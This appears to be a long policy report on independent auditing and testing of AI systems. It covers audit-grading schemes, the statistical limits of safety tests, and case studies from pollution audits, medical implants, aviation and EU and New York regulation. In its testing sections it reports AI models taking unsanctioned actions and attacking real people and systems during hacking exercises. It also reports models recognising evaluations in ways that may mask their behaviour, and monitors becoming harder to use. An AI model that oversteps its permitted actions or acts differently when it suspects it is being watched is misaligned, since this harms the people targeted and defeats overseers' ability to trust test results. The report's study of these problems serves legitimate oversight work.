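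All these schemes treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes grades instead. Its protocol is for audits of AI agents, including those in which other AI agents do the checking. It gives separate grades, from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, for the evidence, and for the "substrate" (the models, tools and hosting on which the auditor's AI and the audited AI depend). The lowest of the three is the grade of the whole audit.

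| Grade | Party | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator or the AI reviews itself | Same model, tools and hosting | The AI's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness |
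| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI component, or checks that anyone can repeat | Records from secure hardware that proves which code ran |

The substrate scale addresses a problem that rules on financial independence ignore. An auditor who owns no shares in a developer may still use the developer's model to read thousands of test transcripts. If that model tends to miss certain kinds of errors, the auditor will probably miss them too.

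Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Then:

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, the first misses 100 out of 1,000. A second reviewer whose errors are independent of the first's would miss only 10 of those 100. If their errors had a correlation of 0.44, the second would miss about 50, and with a correlation of 1 it would miss all 100.

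The figure of 0.44 comes from an earlier experiment, in which nine AI judges from seven model families together provided only about two independent opinions. A formula from survey statistics connects the two numbers:

independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2

Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent opinions. It is uncertain whether this applies to auditing, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, because those judges scored text rather than looked for faults in a company's controls.

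Another worked example uses a hypothetical agent that matches invoices with purchase orders. An internal team checks it with a second agent from the same model family, using logs the provider controls. In two of the four fault categories, the team finds 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed, and in the other two it finds none. An outside firm that uses a different model, a repeatable rule-based check and tamper-proof records finds between 77% and 90% of the missed faults, depending on the category.

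These percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, for example, that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds. Replacing the outside firm with one appointed by a regulator raises the best category from 90% to 100%, but only because they assume that such an auditor reports everything it finds. The ranking of the arrangements is more believable than the sizes of the differences between them.

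Taking the lowest grade also has a weakness, because a 2 for evidence and a 2 for party may not be equally good. In one of the paper's examples, the party has the lowest grade, yet in the model the shared substrate accounts for more of the missed faults. The rule is still useful as a warning because it stops a company from hiding a serious defect in an average.

The party and evidence scales also fit audits of companies. An Illinois auditor whom the developer pays gets a 2 for party. If the auditor relies on ordinary records that the developer could have altered, the evidence and the audit as a whole both get a 1, below the 2 that Ghanem and Al-Bander tentatively suggest for high-risk uses. METR is harder to grade because it does not take developers' money for its evaluations but needs their consent, and the scale has no grade for that combination.

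Authentic records can also be incomplete. A log that is impossible to forge may still cover only one of a company's five models. Under the protocol, auditors should therefore state what each important record covers and leaves out, separately from the grade. Independence doesn't make up for asking the wrong question either. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit can get a high grade for evidence that is well attested but irrelevant.

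Secure hardware and tamper-proof logs would take developers time and money to install. Raising the party's grade from 2 to 3 only requires someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor. The rubric lists notified bodies with regulators and insurers at grade 3, but the stadium company chooses and pays its own notified body, which fits grade 2 better. The EU comes closer to grade 3 for the few systems whose assessment the Commission entrusts to a notified body, though the developer still pays that body directly.

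## How much can an outside test establish about a model?

One success in a test proves that a model can do something, but no test can prove that a model lacks an ability or never fails. A long run of clean results only puts an upper limit on how often the model is likely to fail, and that limit holds only for requests like the ones in the test, sent to the same version of the model under the same conditions.

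### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 requests typical of everyday use and gets no harmful answers. If the model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of such requests, and the tests are independent of one another, then:

chance of no failures in n tests = (1 − p)^n

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If a model passes all 300, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For n tests with no failures, the limit is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

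For a service that answers 100 million requests a day, a limit of 1% is very weak:

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit. But even at one in a million, the service would give 100 harmful answers a day, and a tester who sent 300 requests would have only a 0.03% chance of seeing one. That could be catastrophic if the answers were working instructions for a weapon rather than merely rude replies.

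Real tests are rarely independent, either. A tester may write 30 scenarios and word each one in ten ways. If the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the survey formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to groups of auditors gives:

independent tests = 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

The limit then rises from 1% to more than 5%, although the report can still truthfully mention 300 tests.

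### Why tests seldom resemble real use

The limit covers only the kind of request the tester sampled. Many tests consist of short, self-contained questions, while customers hold conversations that last for hours, attach files and connect the model to their email. Attackers also don't pick requests at random. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts on average, a program that tries 10,000 variations has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

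The choice of sample can change a failure rate more than a thousandfold. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, so the four incidents amount to one per 120 million. Both rates are correct, but the second would greatly understate the risk of giving Claude a hacking exercise with an open internet connection.

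Developers can make tests more like real work. OpenAI, for example, checked GPT-6 Astra's alignment in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks. But a model that made no serious mistakes in 54,000 independent tasks could still make one every 18,000 tasks on average, and tasks from inside an AI company are a poor guide to how a model behaves in a hospital.

Old tests can also overstate a model's abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older vulnerabilities may have been in the model's training data, or the new ones may be harder, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

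### Too little time, money or skill

A low score may reflect the tester's limits instead of the model's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that this network, unlike AISI's earlier ones, had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. By the same arithmetic as before, 12 successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on this network at least 78% of the time.

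GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6. A tester who stopped every run after 15 hours would have recorded at least half of these successes as failures. AISI's results may also understate what the models can do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI acknowledged that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could each improve the results. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which is good evidence that it is weaker but doesn't show that it would fail with more help.

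A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to where a model's abilities end. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none in the top "elite" tier. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so what is harder for a human hacker is not always harder for the model. Its failure on the elite challenges might reflect a fundamental limit or a single missing tool.

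Testers can report how much effort it took to get past a model's safeguards. A result such as "our experts needed seven hours" is more useful than "secure". Safes are rated in a similar way, by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools. The UK government says that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system they tested still had some weakness.

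### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research found Claude Opus 4.6's good behaviour hard to interpret because the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, and later models raise the same problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

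Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without a failure but suspects it is being tested in 288 of them (96%). On the most pessimistic view, those 288 runs provide no evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The other 12 runs are enough to rule out only failure rates above about 22%.

That view is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 uses a narrower measure, which counts only the cases where recognition of a test was linked to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a review of the model's internal states found this link in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. If a tester discarded 43% of 300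 runs without a failure, the remaining 171 would still support an upper limit of about 1.7% on the failure rate. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much, or in which direction, the recognition changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can say whether the right limit is closer to 2% or 22%.

After Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations during a hacking exercise run by AISI, an outside tester, in July 2026, AISI and the developer, Anthropic, found that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

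Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%, but even 10% would be alarming.

When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model's reasoning often treated its targets as simulated, but on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Mistaking the targets for part of a simulation therefore does not seem to explain all of its attacks. The researchers recommend that evaluators count undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.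 That seems right, since a model that wrongly takes real people for simulated ones is dangerous whatever its intentions.

### Faults in the test itself

AISI had misconfigured the network router in Zero Energy, so the models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The results still show that the models could defeat the inner defences, but only a repeat on the repaired network could show whether they could have got that far by the route AISI intended.

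AISI also deliberately simplified the test. It switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, installed no security updates from September 2026 or later, and had nobody watching for intruders. Unlike most company networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. Zorz lists all these caveats, but someone who read only a headline about AI beating the "hardest" test would miss them.

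Faults can also make a test dangerous. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, an outside partner had built the exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Nobody can detect such an error from the score alone. A tester therefore needs to check the transcripts of successes as well as failures, and to publish the faults it finds, as AISI did.

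### The tested model and the released one

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and a later version completed it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Ten attempts are too few to prove that the later version was better at this task, because two identical models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But in three of ten attempts, the later version also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. A certificate based on the first version would not have covered that ability, even though the model's name had not changed.

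The product can change while the model stays the same. A developer can rewrite the standing instructions, loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool overnight. EU law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, but this concept doesn't apply to foundation models. According to Constantin, AISI's Zero Energy runs with GPT-6.2 Astra took place between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release and without its cyber safeguards. The results therefore describe the model's capabilities that week but don't establish what a customer can get it to do.

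### Known weapons, new weapons and a laboratory trial

Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one, and biology is an example. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of either kind, and "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

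Anthropic treated Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. A model's strong test results can directly support the judgement that it has CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic has to infer that a model lacks CB-2 capabilities from what its testers failed to get it to do, and this inference weakens as models improve. In June Anthropic called its CB-2 decision a "much less clear judgment than for previous models", and in September it held its conclusion "with some uncertainty". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that conclusion but doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

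Some of the evidence comes from written exercises. In one test described in Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people wrote a virology protocol. Those who had the model's help made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 11.6 for those who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less worrying result from a trial in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety filters, and 76 to have only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

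The same models did well on written biology tests, where leading models beat experts. Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. The first is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The second is that laboratory work depends on manual skills that people learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The participants also may not have made full use of the models, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work.

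But "no significant difference" needs the same caution as a clean safety test, because both are claims that something is absent. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

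The trial and Anthropic's cards don't contradict each other, because the trial used models about a year older than Mythos 5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, but it does show that a high score on a written test is weak evidence that a novice could carry out the work. Someone would have to repeat the trial to find out whether a current model would help. The trial took eight weeks, while METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release.

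### What a certificate could truthfully say

A tester can truthfully certify what they did, what they found, and how far the findings apply, but not that a foundation model is safe or that it can't help anyone build a weapon.

Some recent documents come close to this. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) opens by disclosing that the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's report and that Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims, calling hidden severe misalignment "very unlikely" and strong covert capabilities "unlikely". It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognize tests more than the company believes.

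Ghanem and Al-Bander also want important audit records to include whether the observation finished. The Zero Energy results show why, because "all 12 runs" is a stronger claim than "all 11 runs that finished".

For Calder, the invented developer whose model outscores biologists once its refusals are removed, an honest certificate might read:

> From 1 to 28 March 2027, the laboratory tested version 4.2 of Calder's model. With refusals removed, the model answered 150 of 200 questions on dangerous biology correctly; experienced biologists averaged 110. With safeguards on, it gave no usable help on any of 300 independent requests from the laboratory's own list. The laboratory is 95% confident that the failure rate for requests of this kind is no higher than about 1%. A skilled attacker got past the safeguards after nine hours. The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 40% of runs, and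 the laboratory can't tell how far this affected the results. The laboratory did not test Calder's internal models, versions that customers have trained further, or languages other than English. This certificate lapses when Calder changes the model or its safeguards.

This text would be more useful to regulators and customers than a one-word seal, though Calder's sales staff would probably prefer the seal. A regulator could use it to ask why Calder released a model with more biological knowledge than a biologist behind safeguards that last nine hours. If the law had set a limit, the regulator could also require Calder to do better. A company that wanted to build a CV-screening tool on the model would learn from the text that nobody had tested the model for bias.

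## How well has third-party assessment worked where it has been tried?

Third-party assessment has a mixed record. The best experiment studied pollution auditors in India. False reports fell by about 80% once factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors and independent engineers rechecked the auditors' readings. Elsewhere, assessors hired by manufacturers missed dangerous products. Evidence on AI is limited and comes mainly from audits of hiring tools in New York City. The nearest parallel to auditing a frontier developer is the EU's audits of large online platforms.

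### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to the factory and to the state's pollution control board. Under strict written rules, the board certified the audit teams, limited each team to 15 factories a year, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years running, and could strike off a firm for false reports. But factories chose and paid their own auditors, and the board rarely checked the work.

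Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the board. They took all 473 factories that qualified for an audit in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a typical audit.
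- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also remeasured pollution at a sample of those factories. Auditors had reported 93% of the factories as within the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Factories under the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the usual cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors probably invented their readings.

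| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings in the same range when engineers measured | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network Duflo and colleagues belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. A few factories with extreme readings account for part of the effect, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

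Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The board's penalties probably explain why. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

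### Which part of the reform did the work?

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But the results can't be explained simply by the new rules attracting better auditors, because many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied.

The evidence on the individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the researchers began paying for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that rechecks also mattered, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately if engineers had recently rechecked one of their clients.

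Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody rechecked them, and a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired again if auditors were not assigned at random. They reasoned this rather than measured it, but it is consistent with the failure of the old safeguards, which had left the auditor dependent on the factory.

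According to 3ie (2019), a funder of impact evaluations that supported the study, the board approved the reform in 2012 and implemented it in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the experiment cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. However, they observed only two years and warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with auditors.

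The AI rules share the main weakness of Gujarat's old system, since developers normally choose and pay their assessors. Illinois bans pay tied to the findings, but an auditor can still hope that a mild report will get it hired again next year. Neither the EU nor Illinois requires anyone to repeat a random sample of the assessor's tests.

Defenders can reply that AI auditors are few and have reputations to protect, unlike the many small firms in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues agree that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without oversight. A better reply is that AI tests are harder to recheck, because two evaluators can honestly get different results from the same model. A recheck could still show whether the auditor ran the tests it reported. Annual random assignment might also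 waste the months an auditor spends learning how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010.

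Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. A German court asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body, and the answer, in case C-219/15, had three parts:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records.
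- It did have to act with due diligence, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
- Its role was to protect patients, but national law decided whether patients could claim damages from it.

The judgment leaves a gap, because a certifier that never checks the records is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to check them. A French appeals court later took a stricter view in a case involving more than 13,000 women. In 2021 the court, in Aix-en-Provence, held that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

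The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *German implant tester faces retrial* reports that TÜV maintained it had acted diligently and followed the rules. PIP had also deliberately deceived it. Courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* notes that a French court found TÜV liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while every German court that had heard a PIP case by then had rejected the claims. In 2023, a court ordered TÜV to pay 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*. That was 13 years after the fraud came to light, so the threat of damages is at best a slow way to discipline a certifier.

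A scandal can reveal what a particular certification procedure is unable to detect, but not how often certifiers fail, because the thousands of sound devices they approve go unreported. PIP made a different product from the one described in its paperwork. An AI developer could likewise train a model on different data from what it documented, or sell a different version from the one it submitted.

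Notified bodies under the AI Act have better tools against this kind of deception than TÜV used, because they can access training data and run their own tests. But Annex VII does not require unannounced audits, whereas the 2017 regulation on medical devices requires them at least once every five years. For software, a cheap substitute would be to buy the product as an ordinary customer and compare it with the certified version. For a frontier developer, the closest equivalent to PIP's gel invoices is the record of how its chips were used. An Illinois auditor would have to argue that seeing this record is "reasonably necessary".

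The EU may now weaken the rule on medical devices. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 press release from the association of TÜV certifiers, warns that the Commission's proposed reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association's members earn money from those audits, but the PIP case also supports keeping them. The European Parliament's health committee has since largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

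### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but the agency delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. Under a programme that Congress mandated, selected Boeing employees judge on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs meet the agency's requirements. The assessors work for the company they assess, so this isn't third-party assessment in the usual sense.

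The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

After an 18-month investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the final report, so it is not a neutral technical inquiry, but its findings about delegation are specific. Business Jet Traveler reports cases in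 which an employee acting for the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

People at Boeing and the FAA therefore had the necessary knowledge, but the process for bringing it into decisions failed. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, also complained that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe" (quoted by Good Morning America), which is the same problem as Calder's faithful adherence to a bad framework.

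The FAA replied that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Commercial flying in the US was extremely safe under the same system of delegation. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and made it an offence for manufacturers to interfere with those employees' work. Legislators apparently accepted that the agency could not do all the checking itself.

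Internal control under the AI Act relies on self-assessment even more than Boeing's arrangement did, because the developer's staff assess a hiring tool without acting for any authority. A defender would answer that a faulty hiring tool is far less dangerous than the aircraft whose crashes killed 346 people. The comparison is closer for frontier developers, where the people who know the most also work for the company. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, so a worried engineer can more safely go around her managers. Embedded evaluators have another employer, but they too need a way to take a serious concern outside the company, such as METR's right to publish its risk assessments of Anthropic.

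### Too few notified bodies for medical devices

The PIP scandal helped persuade the EU to tighten its rules on medical devices in 2017. Notified bodies had to reapply for approval under stricter criteria, and manufacturers then needed new certificates from the bodies that passed. The following figures come from *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), both by Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices. Its members issue about four-fifths of the certificates.

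| Year | Approved notified bodies | Applications to Team-NB members (running total) | Certificates from Team-NB members (running total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

By November 2022 the backlog threatened the supply of medical devices. McCarty (2022), in *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing*, reported that more than 17,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by the end of 2024, and that waiting applications outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many devices that would have needed a new certificate by May 2024. If the manufacturer applied in time, these devices can stay on sale without one until the end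 of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

Medical device certification is still slow. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed every notified body for the Commission. As of February 2026, 62% of the bodies that had certified a quality system typically took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract to issuing the certificate. If the device also needed its own certificate, 51% took 13 to 18 months and another 41% took longer.

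A lack of assessors explains only part of the delay. Just 14 of the 52 notified bodies said more than half of the applications they received were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that in an earlier round of the survey, manufacturers accounted for 58% of the certification time and notified bodies for 42%. If notified bodies had worked twice as fast, an 18-month certification would still have taken more than 14 months.

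More than half of EU device companies also cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to a study by the consultancy EY that RAPS describes. The number of abandoned products doesn't show whether patients lost useful devices or merely outdated ones.

The best reason not to expect a similar queue is that the AI Act sends far fewer systems to notified bodies. But the stadium company could still be delayed. If an AI assessment took as long as a medical device body usually takes to certify a quality system, the company would have had to sign a contract between June and early November 2026 to be ready for 2 December 2027. A software assessment might well be faster, since there is no factory to inspect and no clinical trial to review. If harmonised standards arrive in time, they would let the company assess its own system.

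In both fields the EU dealt with a lack of readiness by postponing its deadlines. This kept useful products on sale, but also products that no assessor had checked against the new rules. A strict requirement for outside assessment can have little effect for years if legislators set the deadline before assessors exist.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the longest-running test of compulsory outside audits for AI. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

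The audit mostly consists of arithmetic. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most successful group. If the CV-screening tool recommends 40% of men and 24% of women:

impact ratio for women = 24% ÷ 40% = 0.6

US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require testing for bias by age or disability, or testing whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

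Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that publishes nothing may therefore have no such tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so the researchers call them all "null compliance".

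The city did little to check whether companies were complying with the law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the law's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the right department.

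The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of unlawful use can count as a separate violation. An employer with a poor impact ratio has a strong reason to risk the fine, because publishing the ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

The EU has avoided some of these faults, because developers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption must register, and the maximum fines are thousands of times higher than New York's. But a developer that decides its software has no listed purpose doesn't have to tell anyone, just as a New York employer doesn't, and the EU doesn't require an outside audit of hiring tools.

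Frontier laws are less exposed to this problem. Only a handful of companies exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds in Illinois, and most are well known. The attorney general could check in an afternoon whether each has published its audit, though judging the quality of the audits would take much longer.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Most of the first reports appeared in November 2024. The auditor examines each of the platform's duties, such as handling complaints, labelling advertisements and reducing "systemic risks" to minors or elections, and reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative.

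These rules are stricter than those in Illinois on independence and access. The auditor may not have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. If the result is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

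Auditors gave their clients negative conclusions on particular duties in several of the first reports. They had more trouble assessing the broadest duty, which requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. An auditor can count how many complaints a platform answered on time, but there is no agreed figure for how many videos about self-harm a teenager's feed may contain before the measures stop being reasonable, so auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own benchmarks. Some also gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating, where an independent opinion would often have been most useful.

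The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for misleading users about what its blue checkmarks meant. But the Commission had published its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out, so the auditors contributed little to that case.

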